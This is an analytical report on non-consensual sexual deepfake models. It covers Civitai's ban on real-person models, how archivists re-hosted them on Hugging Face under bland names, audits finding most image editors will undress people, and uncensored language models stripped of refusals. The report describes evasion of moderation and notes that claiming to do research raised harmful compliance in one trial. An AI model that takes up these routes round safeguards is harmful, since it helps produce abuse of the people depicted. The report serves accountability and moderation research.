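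This criticism relies heavily on Civitai's account, and the company had a commercial interest in presenting itself as the victim of an arbitrary demand. Processors may have had reasons that Civitai left out, such as disputed charges or the legal risk of handling money for a site that hosted tens of thousands of models of real people. The public has no way to learn of any such reasons, which is part of the criticism.

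A payment processor also loses influence over a site when it cuts the site off. While Civitai hoped to keep card payments, it changed its rules within hours. After losing them, it found other ways to take money for mature content, told users that it had "decided to stop asking" for permission, and announced plans for software that would let anyone run their own version of the site. On civitai.red, where mainstream card companies have little left to withhold, it has relaxed one of the rules they prompted.

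A narrower demand might have achieved more. Civitai gave up real-person models within days of losing card payments, but for nine months it refused to give up all sexual content, even though refusing meant losing half its paying customers. If processors had asked only for the removal of real people and let the site keep card payments in return, Civitai would probably have agreed, and they could still have threatened to withdraw if it broke the deal.

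## Where banned models of real people went

In May 2025, after Civitai signalled that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules, a group of users started organising an archive on the chat service Discord. Users were already making copies when, later that month, Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted their models of real people. By July the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still tracking down deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models there.

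### Copies on Hugging Face

Some members shared a program that uploaded models to Hugging Face in batches. The copies had bland names such as "Test model", and their pages did not mention whom they depicted, so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not have found them. The archivists built a separate website where visitors could look up a deleted model, see its original name and sample pictures, and follow a link to the copy. Hugging Face and the archivists' website now split the storage and search that Civitai had provided.

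The reporter found the copies with help from Wagner and Cetinic, who had collected Civitai's records before the ban. Their list of deleted models gave each model's name, old address and hash, a code calculated from a file's contents that can be used to identify it. The reporter looked up models from the list on the archivists' website and followed the links. Hugging Face could have used the same list to check its own files directly, because renaming a file doesn't change its hash. Altering the file does, but the archivists had a reason not to do that, since their website also identified models by hash.

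Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire. The vast majority depicted female celebrities.

Hugging Face had not previously been an important source of such models. When Hawkins and colleagues checked it by hand in December 2024, they found 197, although they looked only at fairly popular models with "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux" in the name. The 5,000 copies were a large addition compared with that count, but they made up less than 0.3% of the site's models.

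### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later the models were still online, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. A Hugging Face spokeswoman told Transformer that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report what they found. Transformer sent the company links to every model it had reviewed, and by 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of the models. It had not banned the most prolific uploaders, and Transformer quickly found more sexual models of celebrities and influencers on their accounts.

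One of the models produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. It had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so someone must have uploaded it around March. That was about two months before Civitai's ban, so the ban cannot be the reason it was uploaded there. *Video Deepfake Abuse* says some models stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests, but Transformer counted that time from the upload and sent its own links only shortly before publishing.

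A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen adapters from one user, all intended for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. Besides the former official, they depicted sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. Many of the women were close to the Republican Party. The file names showed that the adapters were meant for a base model used mainly for pornography, and none of them had an age restriction. Hugging Face had not commented by publication.

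By then the company had removed the model of the teenage-looking actress and some or all of the content from the accounts Transformer had identified in 2025, though most of those accounts still existed. Transformer does not say when the user uploaded the political adapters or whether they came from Civitai, so they may be new work.

Removing models one link at a time is slow, and an unlabelled file is unlikely to attract reports. Wang and colleagues examined a public archive of image models and identified 8,318 harmful ones, few of which were of real people. The archive linked to Hugging Face copies of about a quarter of these. The copies came to 3,820 files in 942 repositories, and about 80% of the repositories had an empty description or none. But only 424 accounts had uploaded the files, and 324 of the repositories, about a third, held more than 100 model files each. Staff could review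 those 324 repositories without waiting for reports.

### Links on 4chan

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied some of the people who use such models. They collected 80,366 posts from a board on the anonymous message site 4chan, where users asked strangers to make sexual images of people they named or whose photographs they posted. The posts date from 27 January to 8 March 2026.

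The team gathered links to models from the posts and from guides that the posts linked to, and found 4,216 that still worked. Publishers had labelled 1,451 of these models as NSFW. Of those, 864 were LoRA adapters, each made to depict one particular person. Female celebrities were the subjects of 98.6% of these adapters, which covered 492 different people. The true number of real-person adapters is probably higher, because the team counted only those labelled NSFW, and most real-person models on Civitai had carried no sexual tags.

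Users shared 98.7% of the NSFW models through the same public archive. Almost all the models they shared this way had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original site had deleted about 900 of them (63%) at least once, but people could still download them through other links.

A few months earlier, *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) had found 156 LoRA files for 141 female celebrities in 4chan comments from June to November 2025. Cui and colleagues also counted models listed in guides, so their higher count does not show that sharing grew.

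### Blocking uploads or deleting them later

Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should focus on preventing harmful models from being published instead of deleting them afterwards. Their data show that a model often remains available after one hub deletes it. The data don't measure how often this happens, because the team kept only working links and so excluded any model that had vanished everywhere.

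Suppose hubs had deleted 1,800 of the models that users once shared, and half of those had disappeared for good. About 900 would remain, the same number as if hubs had deleted 9,000 and 90% had disappeared. Cui and colleagues would have reported 63% in both cases, although deletion worked far better in the second. Wang and colleagues' figures have the same limitation. They found that Civitai had removed 12% of the harmful models in the archive they studied, but that is a share of the archived models, not of the models Civitai removed.

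There is still a good argument for blocking uploads. The 4chan archive got nearly all its NSFW models from the large hubs, so it would have had much less to copy if those hubs had refused them. Blocking also prevents downloads before a model is deleted. Civitai's "Celebrity" models had averaged 433 downloads each by December 2024.

But Cui and colleagues did not observe any hub that blocked uploads, so they could not see how makers would respond. Some might send their files straight to an archive or give them bland names, as the people who copied Civitai's models did. A hub would also have to recognise harmful models at upload, often from very little information, and would sometimes reject harmless ones. Testing the conclusion would require comparing what happened to similar models on a hub that screens uploads and on one that deletes harmful models later.

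Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share the hashes of models they remove, so that other hubs can recognise exact copies. This would have suited the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face well, but it cannot stop the first upload of a new model.

### Why 5,000 copies do not give a survival rate

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai in December 2024. Neither that count nor the 5,000 figure is suitable for estimating the share of models that survived the ban, so their ratio, about 15%, is not a reliable estimate.

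Civitai had more models to delete by May, 50,000 or more according to 404 Media, which would lower the share to 10%. Growth may explain most of the difference. Makers were uploading almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month in December, and nearly five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000. Different ways of counting may explain the rest.

The figure of 5,000 covers only what one reporter found on one site, Hugging Face. 404 Media does not say how many of the deleted models the reporter looked up. If it was 10,000, half of them had copies there, and if it was all 50,000, a tenth did. Copies on other sites, on people's own computers or in private chats would raise the number that survived. Wagner and Cetinic point out that a ban cannot recall files from computers or chats. The average of 433 downloads suggests that someone still has a copy of nearly every model.

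A better measure would be how many of the deleted models the public can still find. Researchers could draw a random sample from Wagner and Cetinic's list, search for each model on the main hubs and archives, and repeat the search every few months. They should also weight the results by past downloads, because if the archivists saved the most popular models first, a small share of the files could account for a large share of the use.

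### Displacement or reduction

The archive that Wang and colleagues studied added a large batch of harmful models on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content and a month before it banned models of real people. The archive had copied Civitai's models, so the same files were now available in two places. Wang and colleagues describe a "migration" from Civitai to the archive, but makers kept publishing on Civitai, adding 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May.

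The most careful test of displacement concerns images, not models. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened after a large site for deepfake pornography closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Activity elsewhere should have risen if the two events had only displaced people, and stayed flat or fallen if they had deterred them.

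Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked at sections of three other sites where people posted or requested fake sexual images. To estimate how many posts each section would have had without the two events, they used a method called synthetic control. They combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average:

Ŷₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ

Here Y₁ₜ is the number of posts in the first comparison section in week t, and the weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. The weights are chosen so that the average closely follows the section of interest before 28 April, when the House voted. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual number of posts and Ŷₜ after that date.

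| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, request board | Posts | +3,294 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 |

The last two gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The other gaps were larger, relative to earlier fluctuations, than any the researchers found when they ran the same test on the comparison sections.

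This is strong evidence against a large overall drop, but weaker evidence of displacement. The closed site had received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if all its users had moved to Site A and posted as often as before, they would account for less than a fifth of the extra posts there. Something else must have contributed, and better AI tools are an obvious candidate. Ordinary pornography sections would not have benefited from those tools in the same way, so comparing against them can't remove the tools' effect. The timing also makes the cause harder to identify, since Site A's rise began in March and 4chan was offline for much of April.

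The data run until the end of September 2025, so they cover the first four months after Civitai's ban. Activity did not collapse, but the ban could have reduced the use of celebrity models without much effect on these totals. Users could keep using adapters they had already downloaded. Most people on the 4chan board wanted images of someone they knew, and Cui and colleagues classified three quarters of the 16,876 requests they found there as being for non-celebrities. Newer tools can undress or animate a person from a single photograph, without an adapter made for that person.

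That board closed in May 2026. Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful content online, reports in *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* that discussion of image-making tools then grew on 4chan's technology board, partly because users wanted to make sexual images of real people. The company found more than 36,000 posts mentioning AI image-making between 20 May and 8 September, or about 320 a day. The closed board had received almost 2,000 posts a day during Cui and colleagues' study. Even if all of these 320 daily posts had been about abuse, which was far from the case, they would have replaced only about a sixth of the closed board's activity. Some users probably moved to private groups, where neither team could count them, but others may have stopped.

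### What the copies may still lack

*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get around them. Civitai's ban created several such obstacles. The archivists' website restored search by name and sample pictures, but only for people who knew about it. On Civitai, someone could come across a model of an actress while browsing for something else, or follow a link from a picture to the adapter that made it, but a Hugging Face page called "Test model" offers neither route.

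Civitai's online generator also let people use a model without installing anything. Someone with a copied file has to set up software, find a compatible base model, and own or rent a good enough graphics card. These extra steps probably prevent less abuse than they might seem to, because people who made sexual images of real women mostly hadn't relied on the generator.

Still, technical skill seems to remain a barrier for many people, since those who could easily make the images themselves would have had little reason to request them on 4chan. Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6% of the requests there to a reply with an image, though the real figure is higher because their face-matching software missed some replies. Sixty-one regular posters supplied about a fifth of all the images and videos. Commercial undressing apps require much less skill, and Butler found links to 54 of them on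 Reddit.

An archive of old files also becomes less useful with time. Adapters need a compatible base model, and makers of real-person models adopted Flux within months of its release. As better base models appear, people have to train new adapters for them, and they can no longer find an audience on Civitai. If the number of new real-person models across all hubs has fallen well below the 2,400 a month that Civitai alone once received, the ban reduced the supply, however many old copies remain. The studies of archives and message boards cannot show whether this happened, because they count models in circulation without separating new ones from old.

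## Hugging Face's content rules and its undressing tools

Hugging Face has had to deal with offensive fine-tunes since at least June 2022, when it blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model trained on a hateful forum. Its rules now forbid sexual content made without consent. But in the summer of 2026, researchers found that most of the leading image editors on the site would undress a person in a picture on request. Visitors could use such tools for free in a browser.

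### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, on more than three years of posts from a 4chan board. The resulting model imitated the style of those posts, including their racism. Kilcher then used it to run bots that posted about 15,000 messages on the same board in a day, without telling other users that the posts came from bots.

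Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the bot experiment inappropriate but at first kept the model online. He argued that researchers could learn how such data affects a model and how the model compares with others, and that it would draw attention to the risks. Kilcher did report a result worth studying, that GPT-4chan did better than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This is probably stronger evidence of a flaw in the test than of 4chan's reliability.

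Hugging Face first limited the model to downloads and soon disabled those too. A notice on the page explained that using the model to generate hate speech, spam or harassment on websites that prohibit bots counted as misuse.

Delangue's first decision was based on what researchers might learn from the file. The later notice was based instead on what other people might do with it, although the file itself had not changed.

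### Judging a model by its possible uses

Gorwa and Veale's 2023 study of how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai moderate models includes GPT-4chan as a case. They argue that AI models are unusually hard to moderate because a model can both contain content and work as an open-ended tool. Assessing GPT-4chan as content involves asking what Kilcher trained it on and what it writes, while assessing it as a tool involves asking who uses it and for what, which a hub usually can't find out.

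They describe four ways hubs have responded: licences that forbid certain uses, limits on access, automated moderation, and policies developed in public. They consider all four useful but limited. Licences are probably the weakest of the four on Hugging Face, where uploaders often replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one.

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, takes a more practical approach by judging projects in context under its rules on synthetic media. To decide whether a project is likely to further a prohibited use, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, its moderators may consider how the maker configured and advertised the project, what the documentation contains, which websites it links to and what kind of help the maker gives users.

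This works well when makers are open about their purpose. A tool advertised for undressing women would fail at once. But a moderator would have had almost no context for judging the unlabelled copies of Civitai's models. A general photo editor passes with better justification, because its maker may sincerely intend it for removing backgrounds, even if many visitors use it for something else.

### What the policy forbids

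A year after GPT-4chan, Hugging Face rewrote its content policy around consent. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company explains that consent covers both what users see and how the site's content represents people's identities.

The policy restricts sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", along with all sexual content involving minors. The wording comes from ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, a copy that an independent monitoring service made in May 2026. Other clauses cover privacy violations and malicious code. The company also reserves the right to moderate other types of content as the technology changes.

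Sexual content as such is not on the list. Users may publish models that draw nude fictional adults, and Hugging Face has a tag for such material. For a clear violation, the company can remove the content, disable access to it, or suspend or close the account. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the policy by 21 October 2026, almost three months after the audit of undressing tools came out.

Moderators can easily judge a fine-tune that its maker advertises for undressing real women, at least if they read the ban on non-consensual sexual content as covering tools that make it. An adapter of an actress with modest sample pictures is harder to judge, because moderators can't tell from the file whether she agreed to it or how people will use it. As 404 Media pointed out when it found the 5,000 copied models, people can also use a model of a real person to make pictures that aren't sexual.

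The policy gives even less guidance on a general image editor. The editor isn't sexual content, and its maker may never have made a sexual picture with it. The violation occurs when a visitor uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks to see her naked. If the visitor keeps the resulting image private, Hugging Face's moderators have no published image to remove.

In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced a rule that comes closer to addressing this problem. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face began to require uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that others will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. eSafety says the rule applies to every account holder, although ConductAtlas labels it as a duty for Australian users. SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked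 by government* reported that Hugging Face must enforce the rule when it learns of breaches or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million.

The duty concerns possible misuse, so it could apply to a general editor whose maker meant no harm. It doesn't mention sexual images of adults, but an editor that will undress adults may well undress children too, so any serious attempt to protect children would probably also prevent much of the misuse against adults.

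### Reports, warnings and gates

Hugging Face relies heavily on users to find violations. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, lists four steps the company considers when users flag a model as high-risk:

- making it less visible in the trending list and in users' feeds;
- asking the uploader to gate it;
- asking the uploader to make it private;
- disabling access.

Gating requires visitors to request access before downloading a model, usually by sharing a username and email address. The uploader can approve each request or let Hugging Face approve them automatically. Gating suits a university that wants to know who is using its hate-speech model, but it is much less useful when the uploader wants the model to spread, because the uploader decides who gets access. Hugging Face can still block access if an uploader refuses to cooperate, as it did with GPT-4chan.

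The "Not For All Audiences" tag also depends on uploaders. Anyone can propose adding it to a model's description, but the uploader has to accept the change. Staff sometimes propose it themselves, as no-mad did for one repository in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. Visitors to a tagged page see a warning, which they can click past or switch off in their settings. The tag protects people who don't want to see sexual content, but not a woman whose face is in the training pictures, even though her consent is also supposed to matter.

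A woman who finds a model of herself on Hugging Face would also have difficulty reporting it. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report about a repository opens a public discussion on its page, whereas reports about comments go to the company's moderators. A public discussion makes sense for a broken file or a disputed licence, because other users can add what they know. But a woman reporting a model of herself this way would draw attention to it, and would have to explain the problem in front of the person who uploaded it.

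Even a private form would not help with a general image editor, because someone who finds a fake nude of herself on a message board has no way to know which of thousands of tools produced it.

### How many Spaces check for nudity

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms, examined these tools in mid-2026, focusing on Spaces, which visitors use in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests.

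For the first, the team collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task on 25 June, with up to 100 Spaces per task. It then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of those that produce pictures or video and look for any step that checks users' requests or the Space's output. A letter that Senator Margaret Hassan later sent to the company from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) puts the number of these Spaces at nearly 500.

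About 3% checked their output, which is roughly 15 Spaces. None checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted.

Most of the 15 or so Spaces used a safety check that comes with Stable Diffusion, so their developers didn't have to write their own. The Space generates a picture and passes it to a second program, which looks for sexually explicit content. If it finds any, the visitor gets a message suggesting a different idea. Perhaps more Spaces would have a safety check if newer image models came with a similar one turned on by default.

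The 3% figure describes the code that developers wrote for their Spaces, not how many Spaces can produce fake nudes. A Space that only sharpens old photographs has little need for a nudity check, and another may send its requests to an outside company that filters them. The language model may also have misread some of the code, but even if it missed checks in 50 Spaces, nearly nine in ten would still have none.

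### Seven of nine editors

A missing check matters only if the model behind the Space can make the picture, so the team tested the models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant in its "Image Editing" category. They gave each of the nine models an AI-generated picture of a person and a six-word request to show the same person topless. Seven produced the image.

The result is a minimum for these nine models, because the team made one plain request and didn't try to trick the two that didn't comply. It isn't an estimate for all the editors on the site, since the top nine are not a random sample, but they are the ones a new visitor is most likely to try.

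The commercial services Gemini and ChatGPT refuse requests to undress people, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Google and OpenAI run their own models and can put filters around them. But on Hugging Face, different people may publish the base model, fine-tune it and build the Space, and each can assume that someone else is responsible for safety.

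### What visitors asked for

The third test measured demand. The researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and, for a week, recorded what visitors submitted. The Spaces produced no pictures and showed every visitor a generic error message.

After removing duplicates, the team had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. Google's open model Gemma 4 sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Bouchaud and Semenzin give the results as percentages, some of which are shares of other percentages. Converting them into approximate counts makes them easier to compare:

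| Submissions | Reported as | Approximate number | Share of all 1,081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 | 73% |
| Undressing or sexualising the person pictured | 83% of sexual ones | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual ones | 53 | 5% |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all | 39 | 4% |

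The remaining 292 or so were ordinary jobs, such as restoring an old picture.

The 53 submissions about minors are the most alarming, but the number depends on a model's judgement of how old someone looks. Some submissions stated an age, which leaves little doubt. Others involved a picture of a clothed girl, where the model could have mistaken a young adult for a minor or the reverse. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report how often the model made such mistakes.

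The 655 submissions may represent fewer than 655 victims. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that some of the people pictured may have been AI-generated. One visitor may also have submitted several pictures or asked for several changes to the same one. To protect visitors' privacy, the team recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so it can't tell how many people sent the 53 submissions about minors and could not have identified them to Hugging Face or the police.

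Very few of the people pictured were recognisable, whereas most models of real people on Civitai depicted someone with a public profile. A maker has to train an adapter for one particular person, so an actress with thousands of fans is a more likely subject than someone's neighbour. An editor works on any photograph the visitor uploads, so it can undress either of them just as easily. Most requests on the 4chan board were also for people who were not celebrities.

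### Is 73% a lower bound?

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not present their Spaces as sexual. This is reasonable for Spaces that are presented that way, since a page called "nudifier" would surely attract a larger share of sexual requests than one called "image editor".

Sexual requests could make up less than 73% of all requests to ordinary image editors on Hugging Face.

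One is the error message. Someone whose request fails may reword it and try again, and the new wording would count as a new submission. A person who wants a nude picture may persist for longer than one who wants a background removed, because the second person has many other tools to choose from. Suppose each visitor with a sexual request tried three wordings and everyone else tried one. If a share p of the visitors had sexual requests, the share of sexual submissions would be

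3p / (3p + 1 − p) = 0.73

This gives p = 0.47, so fewer than half the visitors would have wanted something sexual, even though nearly three quarters of the submissions were sexual. The figure of three is invented, and if ordinary visitors were just as persistent, no correction would be needed. The team could have settled the question by giving each visit a random, anonymous number.

The researchers' Spaces were also new, so a visitor with an ordinary task would probably choose a popular editor with thousands of likes instead. Someone whose request had already failed on several popular editors might try an unknown one. Refusals by Gemini and ChatGPT could have a similar effect on Hugging Face as a whole, by sending it people with sexual requests while other users stay where they are. This would partly explain a higher share of sexual requests on Hugging Face than elsewhere.

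The figure may also be too low. The Spaces displayed instructions not to submit personal information or pictures that visitors had no rights to, which may have put off some of the people the researchers were looking for. Others may have tested the tool with a harmless request first and left when it failed.

Random error is a smaller concern. If the 1,081 submissions had been independent, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points. Repeated attempts by the same people make it larger, but probably not large enough for the true share to be a small minority rather than 73%.

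The 73% figure covers only those Spaces in one week. It strongly suggests that sexual requests are common on ordinary-looking editors, but it is only weak evidence of their exact share on other editors. Hugging Face could get a better figure by asking the developers of a few popular editors to count requests for a week. Repeating the experiment each year would show whether the share is changing.

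### General editors and undressing fine-tunes

The audit's three tests concern Spaces and editing models in general. Bouchaud and Semenzin also found models and Spaces made specifically to undress someone in a photograph, some of them through a simple search for Spaces tagged NSFW. Only these purpose-built tools are harmful specialisations. The audit did not count them, so its figures of 3%, seven of nine and 73% don't show how many exist or whether their number is growing.

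Bouchaud and Semenzin also found pages on which users compared undressing services. Users scored the services on how well they preserved the person's face and how accurate the body looked, and often listed the price beside the scores. The researchers liken this to a shopping guide. These pages contain no model, but they can direct readers to the most effective tools, including ones on other websites. They are also easier to moderate than models because their text states their purpose.

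Deleting every undressing fine-tune from Hugging Face would leave the general editors that complied with the undressing request. Similarly, most sexual pictures on Civitai came from models without an NSFW label. Deleting the fine-tunes could still reduce harm if they produce more convincing pictures than the general editors, and the comparison pages suggest that users care about such differences.

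A researcher could test how much of the ability comes from fine-tuning by giving the same picture and request to each leading editor and its base model. If the base models comply too, their developers are in the best position to prevent it. If the base models refuse and the derivatives comply, the derivatives' makers have removed a protection, perhaps without meaning to.

### Could Hugging Face filter requests?

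Hugging Face reportedly replied that checking every request and result on the site was technically impossible. It acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on it. Both statements come from WIRED's coverage of the audit, which Hassan cites in her letter.

The claim about filtering is partly convincing. A Space is a program that its author can write in almost any way. It may accept typed instructions, a drawing or a file, and some Spaces send the work to a computer elsewhere. A single filter would have to recognise requests and pictures in all these forms across 1.5 million Spaces. Private companies also use Spaces for their own work and might object to Hugging Face inspecting everything they send and receive.

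But the company doesn't need to filter everything. It could start with public Spaces that edit photographs, or with the few hundred that get most of the use. It could also offer authors a ready-made check and require it for photo-editing Spaces. Many Spaces run on Hugging Face's own computers, so the company has more control over them than over a file that somebody has already downloaded.

An imperfect check could still make a large difference. If a check had stopped 90% of the sexual requests in the AI Forensics experiment and wrongly stopped 5% of the others, it would have blocked about 710 of the 789 sexual requests and about 15 of the 292 ordinary ones. These rates are invented, and determined users would look for wordings that get through. A nudity check also can't detect consent, so it would block someone editing a nude photograph of himself.

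In a 5 August update to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics proposed another approach, a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make non-consensual sexual images. The group ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces and found apps that could.

Testing an app is a different and much smaller task than inspecting every request it receives, so this doesn't disprove what Hugging Face said about filtering. The company could test a Space when its author publishes it and again whenever the code changes. An author might make the Space behave differently during a test, but people who publish ordinary editors would have little reason to.

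Deciding what to do with the results is harder, because a test of ability would flag many general editors along with the tools made for undressing people. Removing them all would take useful software away from people who restore family photographs, and doing nothing would make the test pointless. A sensible compromise would be to remove tools whose name or description shows that they exist to undress people, and to let other flagged editors stay online only if their authors add a check on the output.

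Someone could still download the model and run it at home, but these measures would stop people who lack the equipment or patience to do that, who may well be most of the people who use a free tool in a browser. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide for families, notes that most Spaces need no coding or installation and gives the site's minimum age as 13.

### Political reactions and the sale to Nvidia

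Hassan wrote to Delangue on 30 July, two days after AI Forensics published its findings. She is the committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. She asked what review a Space goes through before the public can use it, whether Hugging Face had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what exactly had prevented it. She also asked how people can report to the company that someone has used one of its tools to make sexual images of them.

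She also asked how many tools the company had identified as capable of making such images, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. Those figures would be more informative than another policy statement, because if the company had identified many tools but removed few, that would suggest it was unwilling to act more than unable to find them. She set a deadline of 20 August.

In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported the referral on 30 July. The European Union was then preparing a ban on undressing tools, due to apply from 2 December.

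A referral asks the authorities to look into a matter and doesn't establish that the company broke the law. AI Forensics, which had shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication, made no legal accusation either. It wanted better moderation and said it did not regard the company as the source of the tools or the images.

On 3 September, Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. Hale's *'The planets aligned'* (2026) reports that the deal needs approval from regulators, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date.

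By late October the US Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The inquiry concerns competition, so approval would not settle how the site should moderate its Spaces. Nvidia could afford far more moderators than Hugging Face can, but it also has a commercial interest in people running as many models as possible, because most models run on its chips.

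## Language models with their safety training removed

An uncensored model is a language model from which someone has deliberately removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face listed about 600 models under one common label for uncensored models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by late May 2026, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Most uncensored models run on their users' own computers, where neither the developer nor the hosting site can see what people ask, so researchers know much more about who supplies them than about who uses them.

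### Three counts

The largest survey of uncensored models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. To find candidates, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and listed everything published by 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific, which produced 17,727 repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 3,471 of these as original uncensored models, 8,164 as repackaged copies, 547 as merges, 178 as datasets and the rest as false hits.

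Two earlier studies used other methods. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, selected text-generating models using a list of keywords, without checking that each one had lost its refusals. The list included "roleplay", so some of the models may never have had their refusals removed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, labelled 2,436 models, half of them uncensored, based on their descriptions, then trained software on these examples to sort the rest.

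| Study | Data | Candidates | Counted as uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Not reported | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 17,104 | About 11,000 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 17,727 | 12,360 |

Lin and colleagues kept about 64% of their candidates and 10a Labs kept 70%, which is mildly reassuring. But 10a Labs did not compare GPT-5's decisions with a person's, so its error rate is unknown. Confusing copies with originals could matter more than errors in the total. The census gives 2.4 copies for every original. If a tenth of the "copies" were really originals, that ratio would fall to 1.7, and if a tenth of the "originals" were really copies, it would rise to 2.7.

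There is no sign in the census that people uncensor Alibaba's Qwen models more often than their popularity would predict. Models of Chinese origin made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and have made up between 43% and 55% since the spring of 2025. Qwen accounts for about 80% of that Chinese share, so its recent share of uncensored repositories is around 35% to 45%. By comparison, Qwen made up 69% of all new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026, although the two counts treat repackaged copies differently.

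### How much more the models comply

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models and five ordinary ones. On average, the uncensored models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 judged the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgment of whether the model had complied differed from Sokhansanj's only once. Ordinary models almost never complied with plainly harmful requests, such as one for a script to defraud elderly people, while uncensored models complied with them more than 75% of the time.

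The 20 models were not a random sample, since Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from each family. The ordinary group had only five models, and one of them complied with 39% of the requests. Without it, the group's average would have been about 14%. Among the uncensored models, size had no consistent effect on compliance. One with 14 billion weights came sixth, ahead of several much larger ones, so a user doesn't need a data centre to get a compliant model.

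Only about 3% of the uncensored models' answers were errors or nonsense, and Sokhansanj concludes that their makers did not have to make them less capable to make them compliant. His test can't establish that, because a fluent answer may still be wrong. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, points out that removing a model's safeguards can make it measurably worse.

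That article reports a trial in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, asked 27 models for help with terrorism. The two models with no safeguards left complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, models fully refused only 57% of the time, and compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a wish to cause harm to 42% when the user made the same request but claimed to be doing research. Someone willing to lie can therefore get some harmful answers from an ordinary model, but with an uncensored one they don't need to lie and are seldom refused.

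### Producers and repackagers

The supply depends on two kinds of work. A producer removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, usually at full size. A repackager compresses that upload so that it runs on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of the producers did both.

About 61% of producers published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The owner of the third-largest account claims to belong to the largest account's team, so the three accounts may be only two operations. The search method could exaggerate concentration overall, though, because it listed everything from 15 prolific accounts but found other accounts' models only if they matched a keyword.

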